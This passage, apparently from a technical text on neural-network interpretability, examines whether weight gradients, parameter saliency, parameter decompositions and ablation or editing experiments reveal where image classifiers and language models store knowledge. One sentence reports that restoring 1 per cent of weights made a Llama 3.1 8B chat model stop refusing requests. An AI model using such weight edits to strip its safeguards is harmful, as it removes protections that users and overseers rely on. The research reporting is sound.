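where $h^{l-1}_j$ are the activations coming in from the layer below. Backpropagation assigns the unit a backward signal, $\delta^l_i=\partial S_c/\partial z^l_i$, which is the rate at which the class score changes as $z^l_i$ changes. If the weight $W^l_{ij}$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then $z^l_i$ rises by $\varepsilon h^{l-1}_j$ and the score changes by $\delta^l_i$ times that. The weight gradient is therefore the backward signal times the incoming activation:

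$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial W^l_{ij}}=\delta^l_i\,h^{l-1}_j$$

The input gradient uses the same backward signal, but adds up over the units of the first layer:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i \delta^1_i\,W^1_{ij}$$

The weight gradient has an entry for every weight, while the input gradient has one for each pixel value. In a convolutional layer, each weight acts at every position of the image, and its gradient is the sum over all positions of the products $\delta h$, where $\delta$ is the backpropagated error and $h$ is the input activation. A filter's gradient therefore doesn't show where in the image the filter was active.

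We can also start the backward pass from the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a classifier gives a husky photograph a probability of 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky", these gradients are 0.9 and −0.9. If it gives "husky" a probability close to 1, both are close to zero, and so are all the weight gradients.

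Loss gradients are therefore large for mistakes and small for correct answers. The snow classifier uses its rule for both a husky and a wolf in the snow, but the rule would show up in the gradients for the husky, which it gets wrong, and hardly at all for the wolf, which it gets right. This makes loss gradients useful for finding what to repair in a network, but not for measuring the knowledge it stores.

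### Parameter saliency

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, turned loss gradients into a direct counterpart of the saliency map, which they call parameter saliency. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they take the absolute value of the loss gradient for each weight and average these values over each convolutional filter. If $\alpha_k$ is the set of weights in filter $k$, the average is

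$$\bar s(x,y)_k=\frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

The method averages over filters because earlier research found that single filters often specialise in particular edges, textures or shapes. The images have to come from outside the training set because a fully trained network has loss gradients near zero on its training images.

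In ResNet-50, these averages were much higher in the early layers than in the later ones, whatever the image. Levin and colleagues suggest several reasons, among them that early filters respond to edges and textures found in most photographs, and that early layers have fewer filters, which gives each one more influence. To find the filters that matter unusually much for one image, they standardise each score against the other images in the validation set:

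$$\hat s(x,y)_k=\frac{\bar s(x,y)_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of filter $k$'s score over those images. Suppose an early filter scores 0.6 on an image, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a late filter scores 0.06, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The early filter's standardised score is 1 and the late filter's is 4, so the late filter now ranks higher.

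To test the scores, they pruned filters for each ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified. Pruning a filter means setting its weights to zero, along with the constants that batch normalisation adds, so that its feature map is blank. Pruning the 100 most salient filters cut the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for 100 random filters. Pruning the 100 least salient filters had no effect on it. Confidence in the right class rose most when they pruned about 20 salient filters, and pruning about 30 corrected 12 per cent of the errors. Pruning more corrected fewer images, because the network needs some of those filters to recognise anything in the picture.

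Parameter saliency finds filters that matter to the wrong answer, but it is less clear that these filters are malfunctioning, as Levin and colleagues describe them. When the researchers pruned the filters that were salient for correctly classified images, confidence in the correct answer fell. The simplest explanation for both results is that the scores identify filters that the network's current answer depends on, whether that answer is right or wrong.

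Levin and colleagues also tried updating filters instead of deleting them. For each of over 10,000 misclassified images, they took one step of gradient descent on that image alone, changing only a chosen set of filters. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6 per cent of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network. The definition of saliency partly explains this result, since a small change to a weight with a large loss gradient lowers the loss quickly. They call the experiment a sanity check.

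The effect on other images is more informative. For each image, they found the ten misclassified images with the most similar saliency profiles in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set. The update had used none of these neighbours, yet changing the salient filters corrected more of them than changing random or least salient ones. So the salient filters do influence a kind of mistake across several photographs. "Storing" a judgement also requires that changing those filters leave other judgements as they were, but the reported measures cover only the image itself and its misclassified neighbours.

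The neighbours look meaningful. A Great Pyrenees that the network mistook for a kuvasz (both are large white dogs) had neighbours with the same mistake or its reverse. Basset hounds and beagles that the network confused had been photographed from above or with their legs out of view, so leg length was hard to see. For correctly classified images, 89.0 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours were also correctly classified, compared with only 10.8 per cent for misclassified images.

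Some of this follows from how the score is computed, though. If the network confuses two classes, the backward signal starts positive at one class's output and negative at the other's. The reverse mistake swaps the signs, and taking absolute values makes the two cases alike. Correct answers also have small gradients, so most of their standardised scores are negative, while the scores for errors are mostly positive, which separates the two groups. The basset hounds and beagles are better evidence, because the class labels alone wouldn't group photographs by camera angle.

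### A shark taken for a killer whale

Levin and colleagues also worked backwards from filters to pixels. ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a great white shark as "killer whale". They took the ten most salient filters for this mistake, multiplied their scores by 100 to get a boosted profile, and asked which pixels would move the actual profile towards the boosted one:

$$M_F=\big|\nabla_x D\big(\hat s(x,y),\,s'_F\big)\big|$$

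Here $F$ is the set of chosen filters, $s'_F$ is the boosted profile, and $D$ is the cosine distance between the profiles. The resulting array of pixel scores depends on which filters the user has chosen. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a whole layer and cannot single out an arbitrary set of filters.

The map highlighted a seal and a boat in the photograph. Hiding only the seal, which the network might have mistaken for a killer whale, didn't correct the answer. Hiding all the most strongly highlighted areas did, and hiding the weaker ones as well increased the network's confidence that the photograph showed a shark. When the researchers pasted the seal and the boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75 per cent on average. Killer whales in ImageNet often appear near man-made structures that resemble the boat,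 so the network may have learned to associate sea animals near such structures with killer whales.

This is good evidence about the pixels, because the pasting experiment reproduced the effect in new photographs. It is weaker evidence about the ten filters. Their saliency fell by up to 80 per cent as the researchers covered more of the highlighted area, but covering it also improved the network's answer, and a lower loss generally means smaller loss gradients in many other filters too. To find out whether the ten filters hold the association with killer whales, someone would have to change them and test the network on other photographs of sharks, seals and boats.

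### The same score on networks A and B

Networks A and B compute the same function with different weights, so comparing them shows what we can and can't learn from a weight gradient. The table gives the gradients of the class 1 score at $x=(2,1)$. The hidden activations are $(2,1)$ in A and $(6,1)$ in B, and the backward signals at the hidden units are $(3,1)$ in A and $(1,1)$ in B.

| Connection | A: weight | A: gradient | A: weight × gradient | B: weight | B: gradient | B: weight × gradient |
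|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ to class 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $h_2$ to class 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both networks, the largest gradient is in the layer that does not contain the weight of 3, because a weight's gradient is the product of everything else on its route. On the route from $x_1$ through $h_1$ to class 1, the pixel value is 2 and the weights are 1 and 3, so the weight of 1 has a gradient of $2\times3=6$ and the weight of 3 has a gradient of $2\times1=2$.

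Networks A and B behave identically, and in both, the connection from $h_1$ to class 1 is the one to edit if class 2 should stay unchanged. The weight with the largest gradient is that connection in B, but in A it is the connection from $x_1$ to $h_1$, and editing it would damage class 2.

Standardising against other images removes part of this dependence on scale. If we treat the weights entering a unit as its filter, the gradients for $h_1$'s filter are $(6,3)$ in A and $(2,1)$ in B. They differ by a factor of 3 on every image where the unit is active. Their mean and standard deviation therefore differ by the same factor, and the standardised score is identical. But the gradients for the weights entering class 1 are $(2,1)$ in A and $(6,1)$ in B, so only the first entry changes. Averaging the entries gives $h_1$ more influence over the score in B than in A, and standardising the average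 can't undo that.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient removes the dependence completely, as the table shows. The product estimates how much the score would fall if we deleted the weight. The estimate is exact for the connection from $x_1$ to $h_1$ in A, where the product is 6 and deleting the connection lowers the class 1 score from 7 to 1.

Weight gradients can also distinguish A from C, the network that gives each class its own copy of the first hidden unit. The gradient of the class 2 score is 2 for the connection from $x_1$ to $h_1$ in A and 0 for the connection from $x_1$ to $h_{1a}$ in C. An editor can therefore compare the gradients for several classes to check for side effects, which the saliency maps of A and C do not show.

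All this applies only to the input at which we take the gradient. At $x=(-1,1)$ the unit $h_1$ is inactive, so the gradient with respect to the weight of 3 in A is zero, although that weight remains just as important for images in which $x_1$ is positive.

### Why every layer has the same total

In each network, the products of weight and gradient add up to 7, the class 1 score, in both the first layer and the output layer. These sums equal the class score in any ReLU network without biases.

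The score of such a network, like its input gradient, is a sum over routes through active units, except that each route's product now includes the pixel's value as well as the weights. In A, the two routes with non-zero weights contribute $2\times1\times3=6$ and $1\times1\times1=1$. A weight times its gradient is the total contribution of the routes that use that weight. In a network without shortcuts, every route crosses each layer exactly once, so adding up the products over any layer counts every route once and gives the whole score:

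$$\sum_{i,j}W^l_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial W^l_{ij}}=S_c\qquad\text{for every layer } l$$

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues proved a more general version in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020). It covers any quantity computed from the network's outputs, including the loss, though the common total is then no longer the class score. It also holds for each hidden unit separately. The products for the weights entering a unit, plus the product for its bias, have the same sum as the products for the weights leaving it. The total at the pixels is the same too, so the gradient-times-input map for these networks, $(6,1)$, also adds up to 7.

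*Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a short proof that adjacent layers have equal totals. Rescaling two adjacent layers by $\alpha$ doesn't change the output, so the derivative of the output with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. At $\alpha=1$ that derivative is one layer's total minus the next layer's, so the two totals must be equal. This rescaling is the same symmetry that turns A into B.

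In a simple network with biases, the total for a layer's weights equals the score minus the contributions of the biases in that layer and all later ones. If we add a bias of 1 to $h_1$ in network A, the class 1 score rises to 10. The total for the output layer's weights is now 10, while the total for the first layer's weights is still 7 because the bias contributes the other 3.

So these totals can't show which layer stores a piece of knowledge. The first layer of A has the same total as the output layer, although it contains nothing learned. Tanaka and colleagues' result also holds throughout training and before it begins, when the network has learned nothing. Similarly, a misclassified husky would produce gradients in the layers that the snow classifier borrowed from Inception, although the classifier's rule about snow is in the last layer.

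Average scores are no better for comparing layers. If layers have equal totals, those with more weights have lower averages. In VGG-19, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 filter weights and the largest convolutional layers have about 2.4 million each, so without biases the first layer's average would be more than 1,300 times higher.

Tanaka and colleagues studied this because it causes problems in pruning, where engineers shrink a network by removing the weights with the lowest scores. Weight times gradient as a pruning score dates back to Skeletonization, one of the first pruning algorithms. Two newer methods, SNIP and GraSP, use closely related scores and tend to remove weights mostly from the largest layer. If the target size is small enough, they delete that entire layer while other layers still have weights, and the network can no longer be trained.

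Within a single layer, the scores are more useful, since the law fixes only their total and not how the weights share it. In C, all of $x_1$'s contribution to class 1 passes through $h_{1a}$ and none through $h_{1b}$, so the scores correctly pick out one of the two copies. **A weight's sensitivity is a lead to its role in the network, and does not prove that the weight stores anything.**

### Splitting the weights into components

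A single weight or filter may also be the wrong thing to score. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The paper argues that a single direction in the space of all the network's weights would implement this knowledge, even if it involved many neurons scattered over several layers.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for such directions by writing the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components:

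$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

Each component is a list of values for all the weights. An optimiser adjusts the components so that they add up to the original network's weights, the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and each is simple, meaning it involves few layers and few independent directions. Deleting the components that aren't needed for an input should then leave the output for that input unchanged. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that spread its computations over several layers.

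To decide which components an input needs, this method uses gradients, which brings back some of the problems above. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped them, on the grounds that gradient attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance and sometimes fail the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues. They define importance by ablation instead. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces $U_cV_c^{T}$, called subcomponents, and give each piece an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each input. During training, they multiply each piece by a random factor

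$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1$$

A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The network's output has to stay roughly the same whatever the random numbers $r_c$ are, and a penalty keeps the importances low. So this method tests what happens when pieces of the weights are missing, whereas a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change. It recovered the known mechanisms in the same toy networks and in two harder ones.

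Preferring few components per input doesn't necessarily produce the parts that an editor wants. The output layer of network A, with a row for each class and a column for each hidden unit, can be split like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An image in which only $x_1$ is positive needs just the first piece. That piece combines the class 1 and class 2 rules about $x_1$, so deleting it would remove snow as a sign of both "wolf" and "snowplough". Splitting it by class would make every image with a positive $x_1$ need two pieces instead of one, so the method favours keeping the rules together, and the editor would still have to separate them.

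Later work decomposed language models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2-small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They replaced the random ablations with adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible. As a proof of concept, they also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

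Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested whether such components can guide edits in larger models. They point out that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition reflects what the model does. Their method therefore ties each component to a pattern in the model's activations. They chose a target pattern, deleted the components that seemed to affect it most, and measured how much the target changed relative to other patterns. They then divided this by the result of deleting the same number of random components, so a ratio of 1 means the method did no better than chance.

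The adversarial method scored 0.9 on GPT-2 small, 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.9 on Qwen-3-8B, while Cao and colleagues' method scored 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7. The comparison covers one weight matrix in each model, and Cao and colleagues were testing a rival's method against their own, so another team might get better results from the adversarial method. Even so, components that satisfy a decomposition's own criteria may not be good places to edit.

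A different approach ranks weights by intervening on them. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking by repeatedly choosing how many parts of a model to keep, intervening on the rest, and adjusting the ranking according to the result. The paper applies this method to the weight changes that turned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B into a chat assistant. Restoring 1 per cent of the weights to their earlier values was enough to stop the assistant from refusing requests, while its other abilities remained. This goes further than a gradient because the researchers changed the weights. But it shows only that restoring this 1 per cent is sufficient, and a different 1 per cent might have worked too.

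All of these decompositions were done on toy networks or language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as readily applicable to any architecture, and a convolutional layer does reuse its weights at every position, much as a language model reuses them at every word. But none of these experiments tested whether the method would isolate something like the rule about snow in an image classifier.

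Research on vision models has looked at weights in other ways. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, used the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, to interpret the convolutional layers of image classifiers. Since it works from the matrix alone, its parts need not match how the network uses the weights. In network A's output layer, the largest part is approximately

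$$\begin{pmatrix}3.03&0.92\\0.92&0.28\end{pmatrix}$$

which connects $h_2$ to class 2, although the network itself has no such connection.

*Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (2026) scores weights in a vision task by the absolute value of weight times gradient. But a separate small network encodes each image, and the classifier takes that network's weights as input instead of pixels. The scores are therefore a kind of saliency map for the classifier's input, and they don't apply to the classifier's own weights, which store what it has learned.

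Faults in a vision model's weights are much easier to find when someone has planted them. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), AI agents repaired all 15 models in one test with planted faults, after a median of four runs of each model. The faults included filters shifted by one position and a layer whose weights had the wrong sign. Each fault had an exact inverse and left a recognisable trace, such as an average activation that was the negative of the stored value. A rule that a network learned from its training photographs has no exact inverse, and its weights may look normal.

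## Testing a claimed location by changing the weights

A weight gradient or a decomposition gives a researcher candidates, which are weights that may hold a particular piece of knowledge. To check a candidate, the researcher has to change those weights and run the network again. A claim that certain weights store a judgement, such as "snow means wolf", should pass three tests:

- **Necessity.** Removing the weights removes the judgement, so snow no longer raises the "wolf" score in any photograph.
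- **Sufficiency.** Changing these weights and no others gives the network a different judgement, for example that snow is a sign of a husky.
- **Specificity.** Tabby cats, snowploughs and wolves on grass get the same answers as before.

Passing only one of these means little. Setting the whole first layer to zero removes the snow rule, but it removes everything else too.

### What a single pass leaves open

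Each test compares the network's answers under two settings of the weights. A forward pass gives activations and a backward pass gives gradients, but both use only one setting of the weights and, here, only one image. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, and that prediction can be badly wrong for a deletion.

Suppose a fourth small network, D, has one pixel and a hidden unit that takes over when the other one fails:

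$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2h_1),\qquad S=h_1+h_2$$

At $x=2$, $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 0 and the score is 2. Deleting the connection from $x$ to $h_1$ leaves the score at 2, because $h_1$ drops to 0 and $h_2$ rises to 2. The connection has a weight of 1 and a gradient of 2, so the gradient wrongly predicts that the score will fall to 0. The gradient is zero for every weight that enters or leaves $h_2$, so the backward pass does not show that $h_2$ is a backup.

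Large changes can also switch on units that were inactive, so a single forward pass can't establish sufficiency either. It can't establish specificity, because that is a claim about other images. The last layer is a partial exception. The class scores depend linearly on its weights, so we can use one pass to calculate exactly how any change to that layer would affect the scores, but only for the image used in that pass.

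### Putting a layer back to its starting values

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested whether image classifiers need the trained weights in each layer. They saved each network's random weights before training. After training, they reset one layer to its saved weights, left the other layers unchanged, and measured the error on test images without retraining. In a second version, they gave the layer new random weights from the same distribution. Neither set of random weights contains any information about the training images.

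In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with fresh random values reduced the network to guessing. Resetting a layer to its original starting values did serious damage only in the first layer. Resetting any later layer, including the one that computes the class scores, reduced accuracy only slightly.

Fresh random values do damage because the other layers learned to work with a layer's particular starting values, so the damage doesn't show that training stored anything in that layer. Resetting the layer to its starting values is the better test of storage, because it removes only what training added. The result for the last layer is the most surprising, since its weights are the only ones specific to a single class. Apparently training can shape the lower layers so that nearly arbitrary class weights give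 the right answers.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the layers near the image were again the sensitive ones. Residual networks had sensitive blocks spread throughout their depth. The table shows the test error after Zhang and colleagues reset one residual block at a time, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage of the network.

| Network and dataset | Error when fully trained | Average error with one block reset |
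|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

(The ImageNet errors are high partly because the networks had no batch normalisation. Networks with it showed similar patterns of sensitivity.)

Robust layers can still hold knowledge, because a network may need them as a group even when it needs no single one. When Zhang and colleagues reset all of them together, performance collapsed in most of the deeper networks. They could reset about half the layers at once without this collapse if they chose them well, for example every other one. Network D behaves the same way, since it can lose either hidden unit but not both.

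A separate experiment left these residual blocks at their starting values throughout training. ResNet-152 still reached an error of 9.17 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 35.75 per cent on ImageNet. A network can therefore learn most of the task without training those blocks, which makes it even less likely that a given judgement has to be stored in one of them.

All these figures measure how much the network's overall error rises without a layer's training. They don't show which layer holds the rule about snow.

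### Removing the units that matter to one class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested single units and single classes. Their network was a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and they concentrated on the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. (Here a unit is a filter together with its feature map.)

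They first labelled each unit with a concept. For every unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1 per cent. A separate program marked the regions that showed "snow", "tree" or one of more than 1,800 other concepts. The unit's label was the concept whose regions overlapped most with its own, measured as shared area divided by combined area. One unit matched "airplane" with an overlap of 9 per cent, although no training label named the object. On a different set of photographs, that unit's activation alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy.

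To find out what the units do, the researchers forced them to output zero. This has the same effect as setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the experiment also tests the weights. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of a class on the training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

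| Units in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against the other classes (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

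This is strong evidence of necessity, and it bears much more directly on location than a saliency map does. Bau and colleagues draw the same contrast, writing that saliency methods examine where a network looks, while they examine what it is looking for. Levin and colleagues ran a similar test by pruning filters, but for single mistakes rather than whole classes.

The evidence of specificity is weaker than the table suggests, because an average over 365 classes can hide serious damage to a few of them. If removing the 20 units had lowered accuracy on ten other snowy or mountainous classes by 25 points each, the average would have fallen by about 0.7 points, which is the drop Bau and colleagues report. They also found that the units with the clearest concepts tend to matter to many classes. The owner of the snow classifier can't simply delete a snow unit that serves both "wolf" and "snowplough".

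The experiment also does not show that a unit labelled "snow" holds the network's knowledge of snow. Bau and colleagues chose units by how much removing them harmed performance on a class, but labelled them using a separate measurement. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this line of research because a unit can match a concept without playing that concept's role. It notes that even the best examples overlap with their concept by at most 30 per cent, and puts the average loss in class performance after removing units at about 8 per cent, with a loss of 50 per cent in one extreme case. The average loss is far smaller than the loss for ski resorts, perhaps because the result depends heavily on how many units the experimenter removes and how they are chosen.

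The clearest result on sufficiency in the paper by Bau and colleagues comes from an image generator rather than a classifier. Switching on 20 units associated with doors made the generator add a door to a building, but only in plausible places, such as where a window had been. Activating the same units in the sky had no effect. Whether a set of units can produce an object therefore depends on the activity in the rest of the network.

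### Rewriting how a classifier treats snow

A more direct test of sufficiency is to change a classifier's weights so that it treats one concept as another. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, did this with a VGG-16 that often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and edited one layer so that the snowy road produced the same output as the bare road had.

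Their edit adds a matrix of rank one to the layer's weights:

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{T}$$

Here $d$ is the typical direction of the layer's input where the picture shows snow, $C$ describes how the layer's inputs vary over other images, and an optimiser chooses $\Lambda$. If the layer is linear, the edit changes its output for an input $k$ by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}d)\cdot k$. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity and $d=(1,0)$. The output for $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to $d$, then stays the same, while the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ changes by 60 per cent as much as the output for $d$. The form of the edit therefore makes it somewhat specific to snow, provided that other concepts point in other directions.

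The researchers tested the edited network on Flickr photographs of seven kinds of road scene in the snow, with about 20 of most kinds. The error rate fell for several kinds, though the edit had used only a picture of a police van. Ordinary training on the same picture didn't help. To check for side effects, they tested the edited network on 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, a net loss of three images.

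They also edited CLIP, a model that matches images to text and labels a teapot as an iPod if someone sticks a note saying "iPod" on it. Editing the layer to treat the written word as a blank patch removed all such errors in photographs of six household objects. Training several layers on the same example also corrected many of the errors, but the model began to associate the word "iPod" with teapots and got worse at recognising real iPods.

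These edits do well on sufficiency and fairly well on specificity. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer to edit by trying several and comparing the results in a large artificial test, not by relying on a prior finding about where the network stored its rule. In that test, later layers of VGG-16 generally worked better than earlier ones.

An edit of this kind can succeed without changing the stored rule. The husky and wolf classifier, for example, has its rule about snow in its last layer. Someone could edit one of the borrowed Inception layers below it, which we know don't contain the rule, so that snow produces the same output as grass. The classifier should then stop labeling huskies in snow as wolves, even though the rule is still in the last layer, because that layer no longer receives the signal for snow.

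Such an edit also has limits, because it changes how snow is represented in every later layer. Santurkar and colleagues warn that it may be the wrong edit if some classes need snow for recognition. This would apply to a classifier that also had to recognise snowploughs.

### Where a network keeps wrong labels

Random wrong labels are convenient knowledge to look for in a network, because it can learn them only by memorising the images. Earlier research had suggested that this memorisation happens in the last few layers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing 10 per cent of the labels in three sets of small images and training residual networks and a vision transformer on those sets.

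The first test, which compared gradients, did not single out any layer. In every layer, the mislabelled images contributed as much to the total weight gradient as all the correctly labelled ones. Returning single layers to an earlier stage of training was more informative. The networks had learned few of the wrong labels before the 30th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images), yet returning a late layer to its state before that epoch had little effect on the network's memory of those labels.

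A reset layer may fail because it no longer fits its neighbours, as with the fresh random values Zhang and colleagues used. To deal with this, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting values, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on the correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network then gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels again, so the other layers must have held the information.

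If retraining a layer brings back the wrong labels, the layer was redundant for them, but their absence doesn't prove that the layer held them, because retraining may have found a different solution. In one network trained on digits, retraining the fifth layer brought back more than 70 per cent of the wrong labels at one point, but under 10 per cent remained at the end.

The researchers then searched for the smallest set of channels (feature maps) that a label depends on. They set one channel at a time to zero, each time picking the one whose removal seemed likely to harm the prediction for a given image most and the predictions for a random batch of other images least. In a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to remove 5.1 channels on average to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were scattered over many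 layers. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 per cent higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones.

So the memorised labels pass a test of necessity, and to some degree one of specificity, even though they are not in any particular layer. But the low number may not mean that the network stores each wrong label compactly. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat, and what the network has learned about cats works against the wrong label, so that answer may be easy to change wherever the network stores it.

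Maini and colleagues also found a way to choose the location in advance. During training, they kept some channels always active and gave each image a few further channels that were active only when that image came up. After training, they switched off the image-specific channels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the mislabelled images fell from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network then misclassified were ambiguous or unusual, and it had probably memorised them too. A training procedure can evidently give knowledge a definite place in an image network.

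### When locating a fact does not help to edit it

The most serious problem for the idea that knowledge has a location comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a popular method for locating facts predicts where an edit will work, and found that it hardly does.

The method, causal tracing, works on activations. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The experimenter runs the noisy version again, but this time copies the original activations back in at one word and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the answer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes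 back:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A recovery to 0.462 would give an effect of one half.

For the edits, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single layer, much like the edit from snow to road. They applied it to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, to replace a true fact with a false one, such as moving a university from Spain to Sweden. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

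$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

ROME edits layer 6 because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early and middle layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places there. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and a related method usually edit, but editing those layers still worked.

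Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the rewrite score each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

This comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the large figure for the choice of layer probably reflects mainly the failure at the last one. But the finding also holds for measures with more room to vary. For whether the edit carried over to rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3 per cent. The result was also much the same for the 74 facts that tracing placed in just a few layers.

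They also tried other kinds of edit, in case replacing a fact was the wrong comparison. Erasing a fact is closest to what the snow classifier's owner wants to do. When they edited by ordinary training of one layer, the choice of layer explained 64.3 per cent of the variation in erasure success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 64.6 per cent. Tracing helped most when the edit imitated the tracing experiment by making the model give the true answer to a noisy prompt, but it still added only 3.2 percentage points.

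Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and model editing address different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a forward pass, while someone editing a model needs to know where changing the weights will work best, so success at one doesn't confirm an answer to the other. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in several others, and that many layers could store a fact although only some do. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious why an edit should work in so many places, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

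The experiments covered simple facts in fairly small language models, and the results may not carry over to image classifiers. In a language model like GPT-J, each layer adds its output to a running total, which makes it easy for one layer to override another. ResNets work similarly, but plain VGG networks don't. Still, causal tracing intervenes inside the network, so a saliency map is even weaker evidence of where to edit.

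### Edits that work almost anywhere

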